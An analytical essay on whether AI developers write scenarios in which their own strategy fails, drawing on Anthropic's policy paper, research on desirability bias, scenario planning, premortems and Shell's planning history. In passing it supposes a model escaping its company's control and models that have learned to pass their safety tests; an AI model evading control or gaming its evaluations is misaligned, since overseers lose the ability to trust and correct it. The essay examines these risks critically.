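# Do AI developers imagine futures in which their own strategy fails?

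## What the claim is and what else could explain it

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, describes two futures for the contest over artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. In the good future, but not the bad one, American policymakers have followed the company's advice, chiefly on keeping advanced chips from China.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that build the most capable AI models publish a lot about the future. They expect their technology to transform economies and governments, and some of their leaders think it could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, in an interview that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes. (That essay is an online supplement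 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build AI much smarter than people.) Governments, investors and prospective staff rely on the developers' accounts, partly because outsiders know far less about the systems. But the developers are among those who gain most when readers believe their plans will work.

AI developers may be engaging in motivated scenario construction, which means choosing or shaping imagined futures, knowingly or not, to favour what they want or already plan. If so, there should be few own-failure scenarios, in which the developer carries out its preferred strategy and the result is still bad. An example would be a future in which Washington tightens every export control, American models pull two years ahead, and one of them escapes the control of a company that followed all its own safety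 procedures.

The claim is about whether developers imagine disasters that happen while their own strategy is being followed, which is narrower than a complaint that they are too optimistic. Disasters are common in writing about AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, finds much more work on "threat models", which describe how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, than on "theories of victory", which describe how people could avert one.

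### Four kinds of document and how to test them

A scenario describes a possible future, which planners use to test their plans. They need not say how likely it is, so nobody can score it afterwards. A reader can still check whether the events follow from the starting assumptions, and whether the authors tested their plan against any unfavorable future. Convergence Analysis treats that second check as the core of scenario planning. In its account, planners evaluate a strategy across several plausible futures and, since it will probably work in only some of them, must then judge which are more likely. Planners can also turn a scenario into a tabletop exercise, in which participants role-play a crisis, make decisions and see simulated consequences.

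A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, and later events can show how good it was. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to make and score this way. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have occurred, but there are no similar events, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts after the worst outcome.

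A strategy document sets out what a company intends to do and why, so outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. The company can also look for flaws in the strategy beforehand, using a premortem or a reverse stress test. In a premortem, planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it.

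A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers test it by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. They may call in a red team, a group assigned to attack a system, argument or plan to find its flaws.

Publications mix scenarios with forecasts. Anthropic's two futures are scenarios, but the company also writes that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is a forecast that will be fairly easy to check.

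### A grid and three questions

Imagined futures can mostly be sorted by whether the developer's strategy was carried out and whether things went well. A strategy that consists of advice to governments counts as carried out if governments took the advice.

| | Things went well | Things went badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy carried out** | The success the developer hopes for | The own-failure scenario |
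| **Strategy not carried out** | A good outcome by some other route | The price of ignoring the developer |

An author who describes only the hoped-for success and the consequences of ignoring the developer is making a strong claim without arguing for it, that the strategy is both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. A good outcome reached another way would cast doubt on whether the strategy is necessary. The "carried out, went badly" cell matters more, because it covers futures in which the strategy is not sufficient, and a government that accepts a developer's plan needs to know what happens if the plan is followed fully and still isn't enough.

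The grid is an aid for sorting documents, not an established measure. An empty cell doesn't prove bias, since every author has to leave out almost everything. Convergence Analysis reports that Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of the AI future, with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 distinct scenarios. They reduced these to four. A company that publishes two or three futures has been just as selective, and the useful evidence is which ones it kept.

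When a developer does describe a bad future, three further questions help in assessing it. Is the cause of the failure inside or outside the company? A developer that imagines its plan failing because a rival stole its model concedes less than one that imagines its own managers overruling the safety staff. Does the author give a probability? And does the company link the bad future to a particular finding that would make it stop, delay or otherwise change course?

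In practice, developers answer some of these questions without answering others. In an earlier strategy document, which Convergence Analysis quotes, Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe. In the pessimistic scenarios, the company's safety techniques fail, and Anthropic treats that failure as a sign that the problem has no solution. This belongs in the telling cell, or very near it, so developers do sometimes imagine such futures. But the failure stems from the nature of the technology rather than any fault in the company, and the quoted passage gives no probability. The passage proposes responding by demonstrating the problem convincingly to others, but it sets no threshold at which the company would conclude that its techniques had failed. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is nearly the reverse, a probability with no account of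 what went wrong or whether Anthropic's strategy had been in force at the time.

### Five explanations for an empty cell

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the classic account of motivated reasoning in 1990. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that their wishes affect which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply. Weak or ambiguous evidence leaves more room for this, and evidence about the future of AI is both. Psychologists have also studied a related bias in the laboratory, called desirability bias, in which people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter essay on the 2028 paper, accuses Anthropic of roughly this kind of reasoning, saying it has faith in unquestioned beliefs and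 is unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

Strategic misrepresentation means stating a forecast one does not believe because it serves one's interest. There is reason to doubt that this explains much when the failure is human extinction. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, observed that even corporations need a world in which to make their profits, and expected that people who caused extinction would be surprised to find they had done it. An executive who privately foresaw extinction would have little to gain by hiding it. The cynical reply is that one engineer's resignation hardly changes the odds, while the salary and status are real. *Making Sense of the Death Race* finds a little truth in this reply but considers it exaggerated as an account of most laboratories. The argument from self-preservation also applies only to the very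 worst outcomes. A company can survive and profit while hiding that it expects its safety work to run late or its product to injure some users.

Self-selection can make a whole company too hopeful even if nobody there bends their judgement. Suppose that a hundred engineers estimate the chance that a certain safety approach will work, that the true figure is 50 percent, and that their errors cancel out on average. If only those who put it above 70 percent join the company betting on the approach, everyone at the company is overconfident, although each of them reasoned in good faith. *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies this idea to founders, arguing that people who overestimate their chances are likelier to attempt a hard problem, and that nobody who thought in 2015 that it might be really difficult to give a superintelligent system safe goals founded OpenAI. The essay draws on conversations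 its authors had with many of the people concerned before they started their companies. But its authors want those companies to stop, and they label a good part of their account of the founders' psychology as guesswork.

A fourth possibility is that the document is tailored to its readers. A paper for legislators will focus on what legislators can change, which isn't dishonest. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes the 2028 paper this way and calls its timing "no coincidence". Anthropic itself lists the paper on its policy page, beside proposals for how governments should handle catastrophic risk and job loss. A future in which Congress does everything right and an American laboratory then makes a fatal mistake would be an odd thing to put in such a paper, though legislators might find it useful.

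The last explanation is deliberate planning. If nothing can be done in the worlds where the strategy fails, a sensible planner spends no effort on them and writes about the worlds where effort can help. The cell would then be empty because developers made this calculation, which may be correct.

ChinAI and The Decoder drew two different explanations from the same paper, and its text is consistent with both. Public documents will often be insufficient to decide between such explanations. Private documents, such as board papers, internal memos and staff messages, would provide more evidence.

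| Explanation | What private documents would look like | Other evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | As hopeful as the public ones | Authors examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Gloomier than the public ones | The hopefulness shrinks where false statements carry penalties |
| Self-selection | As hopeful as the public ones | Staff held the same views before they joined; doubters leave |
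| Writing for an audience | Same beliefs, but with failure discussed openly | Emphasis changes with the reader, and stated probabilities do not |
| Deliberate planning | A record of failure worlds that planners assessed and set aside | Plans change when the odds change |

Private documents distinguish misrepresentation from honest error fairly well, but they do little to distinguish motivated reasoning from self-selection. That would require knowing what people thought before they had a stake. Private documents also mostly become available through lawsuits and leaks, and even internal memos may be written to suit their readers. *Making Sense of the Death Race* raises a deeper difficulty, which is that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually anticipate can all differ. Even a complete archive would capture only the first two. More than one explanation may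 also hold at once, since a company's staff can be sincerely optimistic while its communications department is careful about what it says in public.

Public admissions that go against an organisation's own interests are the nearest substitute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made one in its December 2020 strategy update, where Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". So an organisation in this field can publicly admit failure and carry on. But MIRI is only loosely comparable to an AI developer, because it has no AI product to sell and its supporters value such candour. Soares was also reporting a failure that had already happened, which is easier than imagining one in advance.

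### When ignoring failure is the right plan

The case for deliberate planning is easiest to judge with an example, which here uses invented numbers. In this example, a company has one unit of effort to spend. In world A, which has a probability of 0.4, its main strategy can work, and a unit of effort on it prevents 5 units of loss. In world B, which has a probability of 0.6, the main strategy is useless and only a fallback helps. A unit of effort on the fallback then prevents 4 units of loss. The expected loss prevented by each option is its benefit multiplied by the probability of the world in which that benefit arises.

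| Where the unit of effort goes | World A (0.4) | World B (0.6) | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strategy | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fallback | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| A weaker fallback | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The fallback is the better choice, even though it does less good in its own world than the main strategy does in the other. If it prevents only 1 unit, the main strategy is clearly better, and a company can rationally ignore world B even though that world is the likelier of the two. The fallback becomes the better choice at about 3.3 units. But nobody can know whether it would prevent that much without imagining world B in some detail and asking what would help there. A company may rightly conclude that it should ignore failure, but only after doing this exercise.

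The result is also sensitive to the small errors that wishful thinking would produce. With the original fallback, the two options have equal expected value when the probability of world A is 4/9, or about 0.44. A planner who raises that probability from 0.40 to 0.45 will therefore choose the main strategy, at 2.25 against 2.20, and can support the choice with a sound calculation.

The simple example needs two refinements for AI. First, effort usually brings diminishing returns. If a second unit spent on the fallback would prevent only 2 units of loss in world B, it is worth 1.2, less than the 2.0 from a first unit on the main strategy, so a company with two units should fund both. All-or-nothing choices are therefore rarer than the example suggests. Second, the main strategy could do harm. In the table it is merely useless in world B, but building powerful AI on a mistaken theory of safety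 could make things worse there. If it adds 3 units of loss in world B, its value falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and even the weaker fallback is worth more. Not building the system at all is also a fallback and needs a value.

Yudkowsky attacked a corrupted form of this reasoning in April 2022, in a post announcing, half as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He thought humanity's chances were very poor, and warned that people in that position start to assume whatever must be true for their plan to work, and end up planning for a world they do not believe in. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, disliked the slogan but took the warning seriously. In the comments on Ladish's reply, one reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea.

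A simple calculation supports the rule of thumb. If the main strategy needs two independent pieces of luck, each with a probability of 0.4, it gets both with a probability of 0.16, and its expected value drops from 2.0 to 0.8. The weaker fallback, if it prevents its 1 unit in all the remaining worlds, is now worth more, at 0.84. A third assumption of the same kind cuts the main strategy's expected value to 0.32. Each assumption can look tolerable by itself, and an author can write a strategy document without multiplying their probabilities.

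Ladish defends a more hopeful attitude, borrowed from card players who, when losing, play for their "outs", the draws that could still save them. He argues that any successful plan will need several things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one necessary part even when the others look doubtful. That seems correct for an individual researcher, but it is a weaker defence for a company that controls the whole plan and is asking governments to rely on it. Another commenter objects that, unlike a card player counting the outs left in the deck, nobody can list all the ways the future of AI might still go well, and that a planner who is sure no fallback would help may not have found the right one yet. This objection applies especially to companies.

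### Motive can explain either sign

One objection to explaining a developer's forecasts by its motives is that it can gain by playing danger either down or up. Frightened customers and regulators are bad for business, but a technology that might end the world sounds valuable, and strict rules may weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that around 2015 executives could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI was a world-ending issue. If rosy and grim forecasts both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing a developer publishes could count against the charge of self-interest. Critics also have interests, in book sales, donations and being proved right.

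The objection succeeds against a general claim that "developers are biased about risk", but it has much less force against a claim about where in the grid the danger sits. A developer can serve both interests at once by describing a future in which AI is extremely dangerous when others control it, or under other policies, and manageable under the developer's own. A developer that wrote only such futures would rate as alarmist on a measure of overall gloom, yet its cell for futures in which its own strategy fails would still be empty. That pattern is a definite prediction that documents can contradict.

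It also helps to decide, before reading, which way self-interest would bias the developer, based on who the audience is and what the company wants from it. If a critic attributes a missing scenario of the developer's own failure to self-interest, and a published one to the wish to look responsible, the claim of bias can't be tested. Another useful check is to compare the developer's judgement with that of people who have similar knowledge and no stake.

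The second explanation is still sometimes true, since a vivid account of one's own product destroying the world can be good advertising. Asking about a change of course is the best protection against being misled by such an account, because writing one costs a company little. A company risks losing revenue if it commits to withdrawing a profitable model that fails a specified test and lets outsiders see the result.

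## Experiments on wishes, scenarios and techniques for finding flaws

### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Later researchers found the same link between preference and expectation among football fans and professional investment managers. The link looks like desirability bias, in which wanting an outcome makes people expect it, but voters may also come to like a candidate because he seems to be winning, or know something about him that makes them both like him more and expect him to win. To show that the wish itself changes the forecast, experimenters have to create the wish, usually by paying people if a particular outcome occurs.

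Psychologists have run surprisingly few experiments of this kind. For *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) searched for all of them and found 17 reports. Most involved games of chance. Participants learn how many cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict whether the next card will be marked. Across 12 groups (841 people), the odds of predicting a marked card were 2.26 times as high when people wanted one. That is roughly the difference between 40 and 60 percent of people predicting one. But in nine groups (286 people) where experimenters asked how likely a marked card was, or how confident participants felt, wanting one made no difference on average.

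Results for more lifelike events, such as darts matches and trivia contests, fall in between. On average, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. That average may be too high, because it leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect and whose published figures were insufficient to include them.

The review covers only outcomes that participants could not influence. When people have some control, wanting an outcome can be a good reason to think it more likely. For example, a runner who badly wants to win will train harder. So a company is not making the error these experiments measure if it expects its safety research to succeed partly because it will work hard. It could still make that error about things outside its control, such as whether a rival will slow down or how hard it is to make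 powerful AI safe.

To explain why a wish would affect people's predictions but not their probability estimates, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, suggested that people assess evidence fairly realistically but guess in the direction they hope for whenever a forecast feels arbitrary. They tested this in five experiments with between 15 and 54 undergraduates each. In the first four, students earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They could also gain or lose a dollar depending on which outcome occurred, whatever they had predicted, so the best policy was to ignore the dollar when predicting. The table gives the share of predictions that favoured the outcome in question, except in the last row, which gives the average probability that students assigned to it.

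| Task | Outcome pays $1 | Outcome pays nothing | Outcome costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a card | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Answering a hard trivia question | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Answering an almost impossible one | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Judging the probability of a card | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The dollar strongly affected card predictions. It also affected answers to questions where students could only guess, such as whether Paris set up the first police force in 1676 or 1667. It had no significant effect on questions where they knew a little, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder, or on the probabilities they stated. In the fifth experiment, 44 students gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch about each card, and only the hunches tended to favour the outcome that would win them money.

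The gap between predictions and probabilities also appears outside games of chance. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 269 students a team in a close college basketball game and promised them a candy bar if it won. The students then watched the end of the game until the video stopped with ten seconds left. Among those asked which team would win, 75.4 percent named their own, compared with 48.9 percent of those asked which team was more likely to win, although the two questions logically call for the same answer. The difference came from students whose team was behind. Experts may do something similar, since Park and colleagues cite a study in which many oil-industry specialists predicted that exploration wells would succeed while giving them less than a 30 percent chance.

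Weak or balanced evidence makes the bias worse. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had 53 students predict races between toy cars. When the two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75 percent of the time, and students on the blue team did so 43 percent of the time. When the yellow car looked clearly slower, the figures were 10 and 2 percent. The researchers had also expected more bias on courses full of random obstacles, where any prediction is partly a guess. They did not find it in this experiment or in several later ones, which counts against part of the guessing explanation.

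These results suggest that, in what AI developers publish, desirability bias may distort stated probabilities less than flat statements about what will happen. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent could therefore be a better guide to what he believes than a scenario in which everything works out. The bias should also be largest where the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, as it is on many questions about advanced AI. Both points are extrapolations from experiments in which students had a dollar or a candy bar at stake. The experiments may understate the bias in one respect, because Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their optimism when they know they will soon find out whether they were right. Someone describing the world ten years from now has less reason to do so.

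### People who wrote failure scenarios and did not use them

If wishful planners simply fail to think about setbacks, making them do so should solve the problem. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tried this in five experiments with students, reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000).

In the first experiment, 81 students each picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account, chosen at random, of how the work would go. They then predicted when they would finish if the account came true and when they really expected to finish. The realistic accounts were much like the best-case ones, with an average of 0.5 future problems, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst cases. Students rated the plausibility of their realistic accounts at 8.6 out of 10 and of their worst cases at 4.2.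 Writing a worst case did not significantly change when they expected to finish. No student expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them missed it.

A worst case may be too extreme for anyone to take seriously. Independent raters also found the worst cases less plausible, so the students weren't merely making excuses. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore had 107 students write an account without asking them to be pessimistic. The students then supposed that things had turned out differently and wrote a second account, and did the same for a third. The later accounts described more problems, but the students' final predictions followed the first account. In the third experiment, with 99 students, the researchers tested whether the order mattered. Some students wrote the best case first, some wrote the worst case first, and a control group wrote nothing. The groups' final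 predictions did not differ significantly.

The table shows average completion times in days before the deadline, so a negative number means the work was late. In the first experiment, the two scenario columns come from different students.

| Experiment | Optimistic scenario | Pessimistic scenario | Final prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | −0.74 | 1.35 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 1.79 | 0.98 |
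| 3 | 3.04 | 0.38 | 1.83 | 0.70 |

In the second experiment, the students' pessimistic scenarios were on average almost exactly right, but the students disregarded them. In the first experiment, however, the worst cases missed by about as much as the best cases. The optimistic scenarios were not more accurate in any of the three experiments.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked 98 students to write a story about completing their tax returns either early (optimistic) or on the last possible day (pessimistic), and to make it either plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to finish 19.5 days before the deadline, against 11.9 days for an implausible one. Plausibility made no significant difference for the pessimistic stories, where students expected to finish 14.0 days before the deadline after writing a plausible story and 15.8 days after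 an implausible one. The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't rule out that all the pessimistic stories had some small effect.

In the last experiment, 98 other students each read one of these tax stories and the instructions its writer had received, then predicted when the writer would actually finish. On average, readers of optimistic stories predicted that the writer would finish 21.6 days early, and readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6.4 days early. So people did use failure scenarios when the plan was someone else's. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that the writers were motivated to disregard bad news about their own plans. The writers may instead have known things about their circumstances that the readers did not, though the researchers point out that most people are familiar with the steps in a tax return.

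The readers' average forecast was close to the truth, but only because their errors offset each other. Those who read optimistic stories expected the returns nine days too early, and those who read pessimistic stories expected them seven days too late. Outsiders who read a vivid account of an AI company's failure may overreact to it in the same way.

An AI developer can likewise fill the own-failure cell of the grid by describing its failure in detail, then judge the description implausible and leave its dates, budget and plan unchanged. It may do so in good faith, as the students presumably did. This is a further reason to also ask whether the company has tied the scenario to a change of course.

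Feeling in control may explain some of the students' behaviour. Newby-Clark and colleagues mention older studies in which imagining an unwelcome election result, or explaining why a job search might go badly, did change people's forecasts. They suggest that people feel able to overcome obstacles in their own projects, and so treat a possible obstacle as something they will deal with. AI developers are likely to read failure scenarios in the same way, because their safety teams' job is to find and fix problems.

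In an earlier experiment, published in 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues made students' predictions less biased by asking them when they usually finished similar work and then having them write a story in which they finished at the usual time. Either the story or the reminder of past performance could have caused the improvement, but writing a story alone failed in later experiments, which suggests that the reminder was responsible. AI companies have no record of past transitions to superhuman AI, but they know how often their earlier safety projects finished on time.

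### Scenario methods in expert hands

Professional planners have methods for collecting expert opinion and for comparing plans across several futures, and they don't usually stop at a single story of failure. Researchers have tested some of these methods on experts.

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts makes forecasts anonymously, sees the other panellists' answers and reasons, and then revises. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted and lower ones to those they did not, and the rounds of revision reduced this pattern without removing it. The researchers compared preferences the panellists already had instead of creating new ones, so the result has the same weakness as the Roosevelt figures, since an expert who believes that a technology is coming may have learned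 to like it. The result does show that hope and expectation are linked even among experts who give probabilities, which the card experiments alone gave no reason to expect.

The best test of scenario planning on experts comes from American transport. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Company executives, government planners and other specialists judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. At the first two sites, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, after working through one in a group, and after discussing all of them.

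Experts at the port changed 69.5 percent of their judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but their average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Two earlier experiments with students had produced conflicting results on confidence. After using scenarios, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts, while psychology students became surer of theirs. Phadnis and colleagues suggest looking at something other than confidence, and their own results support this, because an average can stay flat while people change their minds in opposite directions.

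The direction of change depended on the scenario. Of the judgements that changed, 62.9 percent became more favourable when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 68.6 percent became less favourable when the group had found it wasteful. The experts may partly have been trying to stay consistent, since they had rated the investments inside the scenario before filling in the questionnaire. Still, the result suggests that whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the conclusions. Readers who see two futures for AI, and find the developer's advice turns out to be right in both, will probably come to think better of that advice.

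Experts who started out certain were much less likely to change their judgements. At the port, they changed 36.5 percent of them after one scenario, compared with 71.3 percent for the whole group. If the self-selection explanation is right and AI companies attract people who are already confident in the company's approach, scenario exercises will have the least effect on the staff who most need them. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65.2 to 50.1 percent after they had seen all the scenarios. That change is useful for any organisation facing an uncertain future, though half the choices still favoured the least flexible option.

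None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Nobody could measure accuracy either, because it will take decades to learn whether the roads and ports are useful. The transport experts changed their minds after using scenarios, while the students did not. One reason may be that the experts had no personal stake in most of the proposals. Another may be that each expert had to divide 100 points among the investments and veto at least one as wasteful in the particular future being considered, whereas the students only had to write a story and name a date. Nobody has tested which difference mattered, but a developer that wanted to use its failure scenarios could easily copy the points and vetoes.

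*There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* (Crawford, 2023) summarises nine studies with managers, executives and postgraduates on three continents. Giving participants real but one-sided information about the business environment before the exercise changed how they viewed the future and which scenarios they developed. The summary is an unpublished conference abstract without effect sizes, so it at most shows the direction of the effect. A company that briefs its own planners will struggle to avoid this problem, because nearly everything its staff read about its strategy comes from people who support it.

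When people imagine or explain an event, they tend to become more convinced that it will happen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' predictions over two decades, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities more than those committed to one big idea, because they could find some merit in every scenario.

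For example, a planner might give failure a 40 percent chance, then write four separate stories of failure and find each one convincing enough to deserve 20 percent. The planner's estimate of failure is now 80 percent, although the planner has learned nothing new about the world. The same process can inflate estimates of success. It contradicts the logic of probability, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told. A long scenario in which a company's plan works step by step may therefore persuade its writers more than it should, and so may a long scenario of catastrophe written by the company's critics.

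*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional sports games. People who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, became worse at predicting which team would win. Scenario writers usually mean their details as illustrations, not forecasts, so the comparison isn't exact. But the finding is a good reason to ask for the overall probability before anyone writes the scenario.

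### Premortems, devil's advocates and competing hypotheses

Other techniques start from a plan or a conclusion and look for what is wrong with it. The premortem is the most popular of these among managers. Its inventor, the psychologist Gary Klein, has supported it by citing *Back to the Future* (1989), a study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington of how people explain events. Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, and managers have repeated this figure since. But in the experiments, participants explained hypothetical events, and the researchers counted and classified their reasons without measuring whether they were correct. People gave fuller and more concrete explanations when they treated the outcome as certain, and it mattered little whether they placed it in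 the past or the future.

That still suggests that telling people "the plan has failed, explain why" will produce a longer list of reasons than asking them "what might go wrong?" But a longer list can contain more wrong reasons as well as more right ones.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole premortem technique in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, others criticised the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing its pros and cons, and a control group did neither. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the alternatives did. The experiment measured confidence but didn't test the plan in an epidemic, so it couldn't show whether the less confident participants were closer to the truth.

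Lower confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was overconfident. Suppose a premortem lowers a team's estimate of success from 90 to 60 percent. If the true chance is 50 percent, the team's expected Brier score improves from 0.41 to 0.26 (lower is better). If the true chance is 90 percent, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.18. Planners are often overconfident, so the reduction will probably help more often than it hurts, but the evidence for this comes from the general record of planners, not from the premortem experiment.

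In a premortem, everyone plays the critic. Some organisations instead assign one person, a devil's advocate, to argue against the majority, whether or not that person believes the argument. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did, including one who was known to hold the minority view.

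Here the researchers measured the quantity and quality of ideas, again with no later event to show who was right. The finding is still awkward for AI companies, because if self-selection has removed most of the people who doubt the strategy, appointing one of the remaining believers to attack it will not fully replace them. A company would do better to keep some actual doubters on its staff and listen to them, which depends more on hiring and promotion than on technique.

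Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support for a favoured view. Analysts list all the reasonable explanations for what they have observed and compare them with the evidence in a grid. They concentrate on evidence that contradicts each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. AI developers could easily adapt the method to their own strategy, with "our safety methods work" as one hypothesis and "our models have learned to pass our tests" as another.

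Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the technique on 50 working intelligence analysts in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned the analysts to use it or not. The evidence in the task implied definite probabilities for each hypothesis, so they could measure error, which the premortem and devil's advocate studies did not do. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. One task with 50 people is not enough to reject the method, but the result shows that a procedure that seems sensible can fail even when professionals use it.

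Only one of these laboratory studies looked at whether people abandon a failing plan. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, participants played a business simulation over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed multiple scenarios were more likely to change. The scenarios helped them believe in a new strategy, and how well the method worked depended on how the player had been doing before. This suggests that managers at an AI developer need a fallback they can believe in, as well as to imagine the main plan failing.

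### People who own the plan

Each group in these experiments resembles AI executives in some respects but not all. Newby-Clark's students considered their own plans, but the plans were for essays and tax returns, and the students worked alone. The transport experts judged large investments but would not have to answer for their recommendations. Dhami's analysts were professionals, but their exercise was unrelated to their employer's strategy. An executive who has raised billions of dollars for a plan, recruited friends to carry it out and defended it in public has far more to lose by doubting it.

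In the card experiments, rewards for accuracy and instructions to be accurate did little to reduce wishful predictions. Making a card desirable multiplied the odds that people would predict it by 2.09 with these incentives or instructions and by 2.31 without them, though the sums were small and the studies few. Newby-Clark and colleagues report preliminary evidence that students who knew they would have to account for their predictions were no more accurate, and they call for further tests.

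Evidence from people who are responsible for the strategy comes mainly from case studies. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (2007) compares a scenario exercise that succeeded in one organisation with another that failed with a top management team. It argues that interviews beforehand can indicate whether an organisation is ready to use the results. These cases are closer to an AI company's situation than any laboratory task, but they differ in too many ways to show why one exercise succeeded and the other failed. If readiness explains the result, scenario exercises will work best in organisations that were already willing to doubt themselves.

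AI developers could use their own staff to run a better experiment than any of these. A company could pick a safety method that it hopes to have ready by a certain date, and ask the managers responsible for it how likely they are to meet that date. Half of the managers, chosen at random, would first imagine that the work had failed and write an account of how it happened. Colleagues from unrelated teams would read the same accounts and give their own probabilities. When the date arrived, the company would know whether writing about failure had changed the managers' forecasts, whether the change had made them more accurate, and whether the colleagues had forecast better than the managers.

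## Forecasts and scenarios by companies in other industries

Companies in older industries have described their own futures for decades, with money at stake, and some of those descriptions are now old enough to check. Oil companies are the closest comparison with AI developers, because they also publish forecasts and scenarios that depend on how much the world uses their product. Builders of railways and bridges are less similar, but anyone can compare their cost estimates with the final bills.

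### Shell's method and what it left out

In 1965, Royal Dutch Shell adopted a planning system that followed oil from the well to the petrol station and looked six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985), who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, explained why the company gave it up. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right, so managers learn to trust them. But forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail just when a big change makes the whole strategy obsolete.

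Shell's alternative was scenario planning. Its planners first separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. Wack's example of the former is the flood that follows a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges, since anyone who knows the river can say when it will reach each town downstream. The planners then built a few internally consistent stories around the remaining uncertainties. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius et al., 2005) stresses that such stories are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". Keeping preferences out makes the method a test of strategy, since almost any strategy will pass if planners describe only futures the company would like.

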